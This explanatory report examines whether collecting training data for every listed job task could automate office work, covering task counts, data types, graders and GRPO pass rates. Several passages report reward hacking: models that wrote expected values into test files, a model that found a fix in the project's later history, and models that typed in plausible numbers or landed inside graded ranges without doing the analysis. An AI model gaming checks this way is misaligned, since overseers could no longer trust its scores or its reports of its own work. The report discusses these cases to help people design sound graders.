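# Can training data be collected for every economically valuable task?

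## The proposal and the terms it uses

Companies first trained general-purpose AI systems mostly on text and images from the public internet. More recently, they have added worked examples and practice exercises for particular kinds of work, such as repairing software or building a spreadsheet. Some researchers think existing training methods would automate most paid work, or at least most office work, if developers had good data for each task. On this view, nobody has to invent a better learning algorithm first, but collecting the data would be a very large job.

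Here, a *task* is a piece of work with a recognisable result that an employer or client pays for. A job consists of many tasks. An accountant, for example, reconciles ledgers, chases missing invoices, files returns and talks nervous clients through audits. A model that can do one of these tasks may be useless at another.

### The claim and its advocates

The plainest statement of the proposal comes from a May 2025 podcast episode, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. (RL is reinforcement learning, explained below. LLMs are large language models, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the intellectual range of a person.) Bricken said that even if AI progress stopped altogether and the models turned out to have no general intelligence, he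 would expect office tasks to be automated within five years, or by about 2030, because they are so valuable and data about them is so easy to collect. He thought this would hold even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed, saying that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided that developers have enough of the right kinds of data.

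This claim describes a minimum outcome. Neither man expected progress to stall, and Douglas said so at the same time. The claim also covers only office work. Douglas thought that robots lag behind mainly because they lack data, since programmers have left an enormous public record of their code, while nobody has recorded the daily movements of a decent fraction of humanity.

Patel then asked whether they meant recordings of everything people do at work or practice exercises built from such recordings. Douglas answered that they meant a mixture, and that the two depend on each other. Long tasks are often easy to judge at the end, for example by whether the website works, whether people like it, or whether the venture made money. But a model can learn from that result only if it already succeeds now and then. A model that had first learned from "every screen in America" could practise on much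 longer tasks than one that had seen only today's internet.

A year later, Will DePue turned the same idea into a programme in *A Stargate for Data* (2026). Stargate is a vast data-centre building project, and DePue wants an effort on that scale for data. He holds that pre-training and reinforcement learning, with the data for each, will be enough for most economically valuable tasks. Unlike Douglas, he makes this conditional on a minimal amount of further algorithmic progress and continued growth in computing power. Given those, he says the "binding constraint" on automating the economy is data coverage, because the data must cover all the applications, workflows and odd cases that are recorded only in private files or in somebody's head. He expects annual spending on data to pass $100 billion by 2030.

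DePue draws an analogy with chess, which people assumed a machine would need general intelligence to play well until chess engines showed otherwise. He expects the same to happen with software, mathematics and the great majority of the economy, with physical work about three years behind. As evidence, he says that present systems are almost always weak in areas the web covers poorly. He thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had covered those fields as thoroughly. He may be right, but models' success at programming may also have another explanation. When Patel asked why models had improved so much faster at software than at anything else, Douglas answered that software is easy to check, since one can see whether a program runs and passes its tests. Code had both plentiful data and automatic marking, so models'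 success at it cannot show how well they would have done with plentiful data alone.

*Coverage* is the share of tasks in an occupation, or in a whole economy, for which developers have training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three things a developer might lack: quantity (more data of a kind it already has), quality (better demonstrations of skills already in its collection), and coverage (knowledge and skills missing from the collection entirely). Gaps in coverage can be subtle. For example, a developer may own thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no step-by-step record of an analyst building one.

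Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) agree with DePue about where the shortage lies, but they think the missing ingredient is simulated workplaces rather than records. In *Sweatshop data is over*, they argued that models now learn best by working inside such simulations, and that designing them takes full-time specialists with deep knowledge of the trade. To train an infrastructure engineer, they wrote, developers would need simulations that test whether a system stays up, resists attack and grows without breaking, whereas older coding exercises mostly checked that a program passed a few simple tests. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds such simulations, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

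### How a model learns a task

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and what it has learned is stored in its *weights*, the numerical strengths of the connections between those units. Training means adjusting these weights, which developers do in stages.

*Pre-training* comes first and uses the most data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples to give it a broad base of information. For text, the model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. As Bricken explained to Patel, the model assigns a probability to each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and training rewards it according to the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The model therefore learns something from every token in every document, and nobody has to grade its predictions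 because the correct next token is already in the text.

The next stage, *post-training*, adapts the model to particular uses. One way to do this is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer trains the model to imitate *demonstrations*, which are examples of a task done well. A demonstration may show only the result, such as a finished contract, or it may be a *trajectory*, the full sequence of steps that led to the result.

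The other way is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and training shifts it towards the attempts that score well. Chris Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI, describe its parts. The *environment* is the setting in which the model practises and the actions it can take there. The *grader* is the test, program or second model that scores each attempt. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of Excel and the task is to make a pivot table showing revenue by region from raw figures. The model opens menus and selects columns, and when it stops, the grader compares its table with a correct one and returns a score. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm changes the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.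 A single copy of Excel can support hundreds of such tasks.

The method works only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If they all get the same score, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. This is why pre-training has to come first. A model with random weights would almost never produce a pivot table, whereas a pre-trained model has a better chance because its training data included many spreadsheet manuals.

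The grader also has to be sound. Douglas described models that found the file containing the tests for their program and wrote in the expected values, earning the score without doing the work. This is usually called *reward hacking*. *Task-specific training data* means anything developers make or choose to teach a model one kind of task, so it includes demonstrations, environments and their graders as well as documents.

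Three further terms describe how much a model can learn from a given amount of data. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks that were not in the training data. Bricken's example was backtracking, which means dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another. Models learn to backtrack while practising hard problems and can in principle do it on any task, though in May 2025 he thought the skill was not yet transferring especially well.

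*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are far more sample efficient than current AI models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though the low end of his range gives a difference of about fifty thousand times, which is still enormous.

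*Learning on the job*, which researchers also call continual learning, means gaining lasting skill from experience after deployment. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, explained its absence in language models with a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by trying the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. In the comparison, a teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and gives written instructions about what went wrong to the next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone. People who used language models in 2025 were in roughly that teacher's position. They could improve the written instructions, but the model did not retain what it had picked up in earlier sessions.

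### Four premises

Douglas, Bricken and DePue were talking and blogging, and none of them set the case out as a formal argument. Put in order, it needs four premises:

1. Present methods can teach a model any task for which developers have good data.
2. Somebody can list the tasks.
3. Developers can obtain the data for each task on the list, or make it.
4. Doing so costs less than the work is worth.

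Douglas came close to asserting the premise about methods. He told Patel that he knew of nothing with a clean enough training signal that developers could not teach to a model, though he conceded that there was no evidence they could teach it as fast as a person learns. If a model fails at a task after a great deal of training, an advocate can always reply that the data was not good enough. The premise is therefore testable only if "good" data is defined by a standard that does not depend on whether the model learns the task. One such standard would require demonstrations that competent practitioners accept as sound and a grader whose scores match expert judgement.

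If developers must teach every task separately, as Bricken's remark about spoon-feeding implies, they need a list of tasks. DePue proposes starting with a census of existing and missing data, then predicting what models in 2030 will still do badly and working backwards from there. Douglas wanted governments to break their economies down into measurable tasks and track how models perform on them, as the benchmark SWE-bench does for software repair. He complained that nobody had built a similar benchmark for tax.

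Bricken said only that the data for office work was easy enough to obtain. DePue expects developers to license private collections where they can and pay experts to create the rest. He also wants someone to persuade important companies to stop deleting their records now, before anyone has offered to buy them. He concedes that much of what the models lack is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people use in their work and have never written down.

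Douglas compared the cost of the data with the total salaries paid for office work and called the exercise trivially worthwhile. Patel argues in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would make no sense to train a human programmer who had to read every public code repository before becoming competent. Training a model this way can make sense because developers pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. However, Douglas compared only totals, and under spoon-feeding each task needs its own data. The cost of that data is spread over far fewer sessions when a few hundred people perform the task than when millions do.

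Each of the four premises may hold for some tasks and fail for others. The proposal then applies only to the tasks for which all four hold, which could still be a large part of the economy.

### Doing every listed task and learning a new one

If all four premises hold for every task on the list, developers would have a system that can do every listed task. This does not mean the system could learn any new task, though people often draw that conclusion.

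Writers on AI have long drawn this distinction. Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, contrasts systems optimised for each task they do well, which he calls the task-based approach, with systems that can understand a new task after little or no training specific to it. Forethought makes a related distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that Google DeepMind applied to both chess and Go, can master either game, but it needs separate training on each, and a network that has learned only chess cannot play Go. The proposal keeps roughly the same learning algorithm and gives it far more data. This produces a network with a great many skills, but developers have to collect more data for each new task.

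The difference may be hard to see at first. A system that could do every task on a complete list would pass any test drawn from that list, and most people would call it general. Its limits would show when a firm adopted new software, a legislature rewrote the tax code, or even when a new manager wanted the reports done differently. Human employees adapt to such changes as they work, and Patel rejects Bricken's five-year forecast mainly for this reason.

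The first kind of system might lead to the second in two ways. Douglas expects reinforcement learning to repeat what happened with pre-training, where early models did well only on the tasks developers had specially tuned them for, and later, larger models could handle a wide range of tasks. If he is right, transfer grows as the list gets longer, and at some point the remaining tasks need little data of their own. The second way is through AI research, which is on the list because it is also paid work. Patel's 2026 essay says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers find a learning algorithm that needs less data. Either way, much of the data collection would become unnecessary, but each depends on an assumption beyond the four premises. DePue would welcome such a breakthrough but says that automating the economy does not have to wait for it.

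It makes sense to judge the premises one at a time because they require different kinds of evidence, including labour statistics, training experiments and invoices. The list of tasks comes first because its length determines how much data developers would have to find and pay for.

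## How many tasks there are to cover

Anyone listing economically valuable tasks would probably start from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a public database in which the US Department of Labor describes what people in each occupation do. Its latest release, 31.0, came out in August 2026. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 short descriptions, such as "Prepare adjusting journal entries", and each belongs to exactly one occupation. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* page, 923 occupations have detailed data, which works out at about 20 tasks each.

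That is a short list for a project on the scale of an economy. If 300 people divided it, each would have about 63 tasks. The difficulty is that one description can cover many different kinds of work.

### What the official list leaves out

The programme's contractor draws a random sample from a list of roughly 18 million American workplaces, then samples workers within them to fill in questionnaires. For occupations that are rare, new or hard to reach, it recruits experts with five years' experience of doing, teaching or supervising the work. The samples are small. O\*NET's plan, filed with the White House budget office, sets a target of 20 completed copies of each questionnaire per occupation, and the contractor may stop looking for more once it is sure of 15. O\*NET then uses ratings of relevance and importance to separate an occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones.

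The contractor also leaves some workers out on purpose. A few bricklayers work for hospitals, but asking hospitals about bricklayers wasted people's time and made the survey staff look ill-informed. So the survey of each occupation now concentrates on the industries where it is common, and has to cover only half of the people who do it. The programme checked this policy on 18 occupations and found that cutting coverage from 80 per cent to 50 per cent barely changed the estimates. But those estimates are averages, which can stay steady even if tasks that only hospital bricklayers do never reach the list.

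O\*NET is meant to help people tell one occupation from another, so none of this is a fault in it. According to the same plan, the data will not necessarily capture the subtle differences between jobs in different industries. A developer who wants a model to do an accountant's job has to consider those differences, although a student choosing between accountancy and actuarial work can ignore them.

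Many of these descriptions also lack a recognisable result, which the earlier definition of a task requires. Accountants, for example, "confer with company officials about financial and regulatory matters", and it is hard to say when they have finished or how a grader would mark the conversation. Even the clearer descriptions omit what the worker starts with and what would count as good work. Somebody has to add these details before a model can practise the task.

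### Turning the list into exercises

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech did this for most of the list in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), though to test models rather than to train them. They started with the 18,786 tasks in an earlier release of the list and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick out those on which a language model could save a worker at least 10 per cent of the time. This excluded mainly physical work and left 11,768 tasks.

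A newer model, GPT-5, then wrote six *instances* of each task. An instance is a self-contained scenario of about 150 words, such as one client with one tax question. GPT-5 also checked the instances and rejected any that covered too little of the task, required more than a written answer, or left out information needed to solve it. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, 232 tasks still lacked enough valid instances, which left 11,536 tasks with a total of 69,216 instances.

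People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then reviewed a scenario. If they found it unrealistic or unrepresentative, the researchers replaced it. Otherwise, the workers marked answers to it from five language models, without knowing that machines had written them. Workers never rejected all six scenarios for a task. By July 2026 the survey had covered 6,648 tasks through 12,078 instances, in nearly every part of the US labour market, whereas GDPval, an earlier benchmark, covers 44 occupations.

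A developer can use a language model to draft plausible exercises for most of the official list of office tasks. But GPT-5 was given only an occupation's title and a brief task description. That is enough to write a typical tax question, but it doesn't show how tax work differs between a dairy co-operative and a film studio. Six typical instances are enough to test roughly whether a model can do a task, but far too few to teach it every form the task takes.

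### One tax return, cut finer

The accountant's entry shows how quickly the forms multiply. O\*NET OnLine's *Accountants and Auditors* profile has 29 tasks, and one of them is to compute taxes owed and prepare tax returns. The same profile lists 22 tax-preparation packages. Each of the 50 states has its own tax rules. Suppose the developer also distinguishes five kinds of taxpayer (employees, sole traders, partnerships, companies and trusts) and ten industries. The number of combinations is then

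22 × 50 × 5 × 10 = 55,000.

That is nearly three times the length of the entire O\*NET list, and it comes from only one of an accountant's 29 tasks, in one country. It also leaves out differences between accounting firms. Each has its own clients and way of naming files, and perhaps a senior partner who wants the working papers in a particular order.

Nobody learns to prepare tax returns 55,000 times, of course. If a model can learn the software, the state, the kind of taxpayer and the industry separately and then combine them, the developer needs material on

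22 + 50 + 5 + 10 = 87

subjects, which is a manageable number. Some combinations will still need material of their own. Where a state's depreciation rules depart from the federal ones, a farm full of machinery needs a second set of calculations that an employee's return never touches. How many such cases there are is a question for a tax specialist, and the answer will differ from one task to the next.

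The work can also be divided into broader tasks. The previous release, O\*NET 30.3, groups the same work into 2,087 "detailed work activities" and, above those, 332 intermediate ones. A developer could treat "Calculate tax information", one of the detailed activities, as a single task. For collecting data, it is sensible to count two pieces of work as separate tasks when training a model on good examples of one doesn't enable it to do the other. The number of tasks then depends on the model as well as the economy and falls as transfer improves, so it can't be found from a labour survey.

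### The macrophage objection

All of these counts assume that someone can list the variations in advance. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that this is possible even for one job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it.

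Patel thinks this reply misses why employers value people. The model would have to be trained to recognise macrophages on slides prepared the way this particular laboratory prepares them, then trained again for the next small task specific to that laboratory, and so on. He doesn't dispute that each round of training is feasible, but he argues that building it would cost more than it was worth, whereas the biologist learns such things from an explanation or from practice. He adds that everyone does a hundred things a day that require judgement and local knowledge, and that these differ from person to person and from day to day. He concludes that no predefined set of skills is enough to automate even one job.

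He also considers the answer that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than teaching it again at every company. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs depends on company-specific skills.

The example makes it plausible that a model trained on one laboratory's slides would struggle with another's, but it supports only part of the conclusion. A model trained on slides from a thousand laboratories might cope well with slides from the next, because it would have seen most of the ways people prepare them. Whether it would has to be tested by experiment. The point that tasks change from day to day is harder to answer, because a list of this year's tasks cannot include the ones the biologist's supervisor will think of next March.

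### Supplying the variation as context

An advocate of data collection can reply that the model doesn't need training on every local variation. The developer can teach the general skill, and the user can supply the rest in the prompt, such as the laboratory's protocol, a few labelled slides or last year's tax return. People also need to be told these things when they start a job. If this is right, developers don't need to train the model on differences among the 50 states or on a senior partner's preferences.

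The MIT study is a partial test, because its scenarios had to include everything needed for an answer. Across all the models and scenarios, workers judged 60 per cent of the answers good enough to use without edits, and 49.7 per cent at least as good as an average worker's. The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, and the newer ones did better, so those figures probably understate what current models can do. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

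Success rates also varied less between fields than one might expect if each occupation needed its own training data, from 49.8 per cent in legal work to 69 per cent in the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. Computer and mathematical work, where public data is plentiful, scored 55.6 per cent, which is below the average, but its tasks were much longer than most, so these scores are a poor basis for ranking the fields. No field scored near zero. This suggests that the models could already do a fair share of the official list when given the facts, so a developer would not have to start from nothing on all 11,768 tasks.

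The study is weaker evidence about Patel's objection, because GPT-5 had already put the relevant facts into about 150 words, which removed most of the difficulty he describes. In a real office, finding out which facts matter is often much of the work, and they may be in an old email or known only to a colleague who is away. The study also left out tasks that involve opening and editing files, and those that involve exchanges with other people too long to condense into one scenario. Mertens and colleagues warn that giving a model the information it needs may be difficult or costly in practice, and that regulations may restrict it. A direct test, which this study was not designed to be, would set the same task at many firms and compare a model given each firm's documents with a model trained on that firm's past work.

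The reply is therefore strong wherever the variation is already written down. States publish their tax rules, and software companies publish manuals. A firm can attach a file of its preferences to every session, so it matters less that the model retains nothing from the day before. The macrophage is a harder case because the biologist could supply labelled slides but may not be able to say what she looks for, and a few examples may not be enough. For work like hers, context can replace training data only if the model learns from a few examples about as quickly as a new colleague would.

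### Why the last few tasks matter

Suppose that, by one means or another, developers cover nearly everything. Nearly everything can still be a long way from a complete job. If a job needs 20 tasks and a model does each of them correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 go right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36 per cent. For all 20 to succeed 95 per cent of the time, the model would have to do each one correctly about 99.7 per cent of the time.

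This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and they may well not be. If the model fails on all 20 tasks for the most awkward 5 per cent of clients and succeeds on all 20 for the rest, the whole job goes right 95 per cent of the time. If each failure falls on a different client, the whole job might never go right. A person who checks the work along the way will also correct some of the failures. The 36 per cent figure illustrates how errors accumulate, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular job.

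Suppose developers have good data for 95 per cent of all tasks, the gaps are scattered at random, and every occupation consists of 20 tasks. Then only about 36 per cent of occupations, or roughly 330 of the 923, would have no gaps. In reality the gaps would be concentrated in certain occupations, since physical work would account for many of them, so more occupations would have none. Even so, automating most tasks is very different from automating most jobs, and it is easy to confuse the two when talking about "most paid work".

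DePue argues that this justifies spending more on data. A dataset that improves performance by 1 per cent, he writes, can be worth a price that once looked absurd if it lets a system do all of a job instead of 99 per cent of it. He calls this "O-ring logic", after an idea in economics about work in which one faulty part ruins the whole. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. He expects each further dataset to become more valuable as models improve.

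The 20-task job shows why that could be true. If each task has a 95 per cent chance of success, perfecting one raises the chance of completing the whole job from about 36 to 38 per cent. If the other 19 are already perfect, the same improvement raises it from 95 to 100 per cent, more than twice the gain for the same data.

There is a limit to what the last dataset is worth, however, because a firm whose model does 19 tasks out of 20 can pay a person to do the other one. The firm would pay no more for the missing data than it would save on wages and on the trouble of handing work back and forth. For a task that takes ten minutes a week, the saving is very small per firm, although the total across a large occupation could still be considerable. For a task that requires someone to watch the whole process, the saving could be most of a salary. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to change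 in this way rather than disappear, with people keeping the parts they still do better.

DePue's argument also depends on there being a last dataset to collect. If Patel is right that each week brings tasks nobody listed, a developer who pays a high price for what looks like the last dataset will still need more.

### Keeping the list current

The official list of tasks is always somewhat out of date. The U.S. Department of Labor collects data on about 200 occupations a year, so a full round takes more than four years. A separate O\*NET file, *Emerging Tasks*, holds 338 new or revised descriptions that analysts have proposed for future surveys, drawing on workers' comments, research on new technology and information from professional associations. One technology can affect many jobs. The release notes in O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* list emerging tasks related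 to drones in 55 occupations. It was September 2026 before O\*NET announced a new scheme for describing working conditions that includes remote work and the electronic monitoring of staff, for use in a future release.

Despite all this, the total rose by only 52 between the release that the MIT team used and the current one. Part of the reason must be that the descriptions are so general. Accountants will "compute taxes owed and prepare tax returns" however the tax code changes, so the entry stays accurate even when the work changes. A more detailed list would need revising sooner. Training data is also more specific, so it goes out of date more easily. If a state changes its depreciation rules, every worked example that relied on the old ones would train a model to prepare returns incorrectly, and a new version of the tax software can make recordings of people using the old one obsolete.

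A developer could also handle some of this through context, by attaching the new rules to the prompt. Otherwise somebody has to find and replace the outdated examples every year the model is in use. A commenter on DePue's post suggested that the model instead learn on the job, by training on private data that never leaves the firm that owns it. Such a model could learn the new rules as the accountant does, but this would require the advance in learning that Bricken and DePue say the economy does not need to wait for.

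## What data a task needs, and how much

For each task on the list, a developer has to decide what data to collect. Valuing a company is a useful example because it is common office work that analysts do mostly in a spreadsheet. They take the company's past accounts, forecast the next several years, and use the forecast to estimate what a share should be worth. They call the resulting workbook of linked sheets a financial model. A developer could teach this task with several kinds of data, but each leaves something out.

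### The forms data can take

Finished workbooks are the easiest data to collect, since firms already have thousands of them. They show what the sheets should contain, how they connect and which numbers an analyst found plausible. They don't show the order she built them in, the versions she threw away, or why she expected sales to grow by 4 per cent rather than 6. Finished work may be enough where the steps are obvious from the result, as with a standard letter.

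Using one person's finished work as the answer key is risky. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took workbooks that different professionals had built for the same company and graded each against another, allowing ordinary tolerances such as 5 per cent on revenue and 10 per cent on the share price. The median workbook matched its counterpart on only a third of the quantities compared. In 14 comparisons, both analysts had used the same year's accounts and stated a share price, but in none of them were the two prices within 10 per cent of each other. A developer who marked a model down for every departure from one analyst's workbook would penalise answers that another analyst would defend.

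A trajectory adds the steps, including each formula the analyst typed and each source she opened. It omits her reasons unless she writes them down. A model trained to imitate it will also pick up her bad habits. According to Barber and Denain, imitation needs only one good trajectory, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality. Imitation therefore suits tasks where good work is fairly easy to produce but hard to grade reliably. Trajectories can also come from models, because developers save a model's successful attempts and train on those.

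A screen recording captures the work without asking the worker to write anything, so it suits processes that nobody has documented. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one job could record about 300 years of experience in four months, though it expects AI systems to learn far more efficiently by the time anyone does this. Recordings miss phone calls and thinking, and video alone doesn't show which key or button caused a change on the screen. A system may be able to learn those connections from a record of clicks and keystrokes for only a small share of the video. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned to predict the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of video. Only 100 of those hours came with a record of the mouse and keyboard, yet the system learned most of what a version with that record for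 every hour did about the effects of each action. However, a system that can predict what a click will do still has much to learn before it knows which click a good accountant would make.

An environment with a grader lets a model practise and scores its attempts, so the model can learn without examples of good work and find methods that nobody demonstrated. This is the best choice when a result is easy to check and the model already succeeds sometimes. The model learns nothing about qualities the grader doesn't measure, and it may learn the environment's faults. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

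Where no program can check the result, experts can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a second AI model uses to score each attempt. OpenAI, for example, had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for answers about health, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Dylan Patel and AJ for the research firm SemiAnalysis. A rubric describes good work without showing how to produce it, so the model being trained must already be able to produce some good work. The rubric also leaves out whatever the experts forgot to mention or couldn't put into words.

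### One spreadsheet task in full

Lu and colleagues built 196 valuation tasks from a collection of 1,001 professional workbooks. They used the tasks mainly to test models, but developers can also train models on tasks of this kind.

The prompt is an instruction to build a complete valuation of a company as of a stated date. The files contain three years of the company's audited accounts, an outline of its business segments and any guidance its management has published. Lu and colleagues left out other analysts' forecasts because the model should make its own. The model has tools for running Python code and writing files, but no internet access, and it must finish within 50 turns and 30 minutes. It must produce an eleven-sheet workbook driven by formulas, a short investment memo with three to five claims that events could prove wrong, and a file that gives a source for every key assumption.

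The grader makes up to 56 checks. Ordinary code handles 29 of them, such as whether the historical figures match the accounts. Four more apply numerical rules, such as whether the discount rate, which converts future cash into today's money, is within the range professionals use. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judges the other 23 against written rubrics, for example whether the risks in the memo correspond to anything in the forecast. It judges each one five times, and the majority verdict counts. Each check earns 0, 60 or 100 points, and the grader averages the scores in groups.

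Eight further tests check for faults that make a workbook unusable, and failing any of them caps the total score. One workbook passed 96 per cent of its checks although its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years. The average would have given it 60, the mark for work that is professional throughout, but the cap reduced its score to 40.

To validate the scores, Lu and colleagues gave the tasks to 55 people, without the half-hour limit. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The AI judge agreed with the consensus of three experts 86.7 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (89.4 per cent). This is close to the standard for a good grader suggested earlier, but it took a great deal of work for one kind of spreadsheet.

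### Scoring well without doing the work

If the grader checked only whether the forecast looked reasonable, a model could pass by typing in plausible numbers instead of building the formulas that produce them. The forecast would then not update when someone changed an assumption. Lu and colleagues therefore cap the score of any workbook with a typed-in forecast.

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) encountered a cruder version of the problem in *MBABench-2.0*. They wrote 129 criteria for 101 spreadsheet tasks. Many of the criteria concern layout and formatting, so a model that returned the starting file unchanged would generally score around 50 per cent. Their main measure, the pass rate, is much stricter, requiring every numerical answer to be right and allowing only a few other faults. They also report the score because many of the systems they tested passed no tasks.

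They also found workbooks with safety checks that could hardly fail. In one, the model forecast a figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values of those years. In another, a summary cell displayed "OK" even when the checks it summarized returned errors, because its formula counted only cells marked "FAIL". These may be ordinary mistakes, but if a developer rewarded models for an "OK" in the summary cell, training would reinforce the mistake along with the sound work.

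The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good task. In one of their examples, a model has to fix a program and finds the fix in the project's later history. One supplier said that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

Some loopholes are hard to close. Because competent analysts disagree about the discount rate, Lu and colleagues had to accept a range of answers, and a model can often land inside it by giving a typical industry figure without studying the company. Something like this may have happened when they fine-tuned a model on 146 selected trajectories. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, with the gains concentrated on quantities graded by range, but its score for assumptions fell by 4.9 and its overall score hardly changed. They concluded that the model had learned from the data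 where professionals' numbers usually lie, but not the judgement behind them.

### How scores change the model

Suppose a model attempts the valuation eight times and the grader passes two. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, turns those results into an update to the model as follows.

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
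2. The grader gives each attempt a score, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to repeat the steps in above-average attempts and less likely to repeat those in below-average ones. A limit on the size of each adjustment stops one lucky group from changing the model too much.

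*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the comparison in the third step as

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. With two passes in eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each pass therefore gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

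In this basic form, every step in an attempt gets the same score. If a successful attempt included ten minutes of pointless reformatting, training makes the reformatting more likely too, and it takes many attempts to distinguish the useful steps from the useless ones. Patel and AJ point out that the signal gets weaker as tasks get longer, because the model takes many more steps for each score.

### Why pass rates matter

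A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because every score equals the average and the formula gives no learning signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always solved or never solved in 512 attempts. The learning signal vanished, and the remaining update came mainly from a term that keeps the model close to its original state.

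A task with pass rate p gives a group of n attempts a mixture of passes and failures with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

assuming that the attempts are independent. For groups of 8 and 64 this works out as follows.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixture in 8 attempts | Chance of a mixture in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% |
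| 98% | 15% | 73% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this reasoning to concentrate training on problems with pass rates between 20 and 80 per cent. Several practitioners gave Barber and Denain a lower floor of 2 or 3 per cent, which makes sense for a developer who can run 64 or 128 attempts at each task. With eight attempts, about 85 per cent of the groups at a 2 per cent pass rate would be wasted.

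One of their interviewees also suggested retiring a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. Nearly all groups in the table are still mixed at that point, so the more likely reason is that the computing time would be more useful on a harder task. Another suggestion was to include some tasks that the model always fails, because they can become learnable as it improves on the rest. A developer then has to check that those tasks are possible, for instance by having a second person solve them without seeing the answer.

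Even on ordinary training problems, much of the practice is wasted. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports results for groups of attempts early in training, using three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models. For the smallest, 61 per cent of groups were entirely wrong, about 5 per cent were entirely right, and only the 34 per cent that were mixed were useful. For the larger two, between 44 and 49 per cent were mixed.

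A developer can sometimes still use a task that is too hard for the model. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes giving the model the opening of a correct solution and leaving it to finish. A longer opening usually raises the pass rate, so the developer can adjust the difficulty, and a substantial share of the problems that had been too hard became learnable. For the valuation task, this might mean supplying a workbook with the revenue forecast already built. This method requires a demonstration as well as a grader, which is one reason to collect both. Partial credit can also help, because two attempts that fail overall may still earn different scores.

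But a good pass rate doesn't guarantee that the model will learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 problems on which models had improved slowly. Thirty-five of them produced at least as many usable updates as the average learnable problem, but the models still made little progress on them.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

When training stalls, a developer has to know whether the data lacks quantity, quality or coverage, because each shortage calls for a different remedy. Forethought credits this distinction to Herbie Bradley.

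Suppose a developer has a few hundred trajectories of analysts valuing manufacturers. If each new batch improves the model's valuations of manufacturers, the problem is quantity, and the developer should buy more. If junior analysts made the trajectories, the problem may be quality, and the remedy is to hire senior analysts or discard the worst examples. If the model values banks badly, the problem is probably coverage. Analysts value banks by a different method, based on dividends, and more trajectories about manufacturers would be a poor way to teach it.

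Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it matches the best that people can produce. Data of that quality would still be useful for most office tasks, since a model that matched a senior analyst would be good enough to employ.

### How many examples are enough

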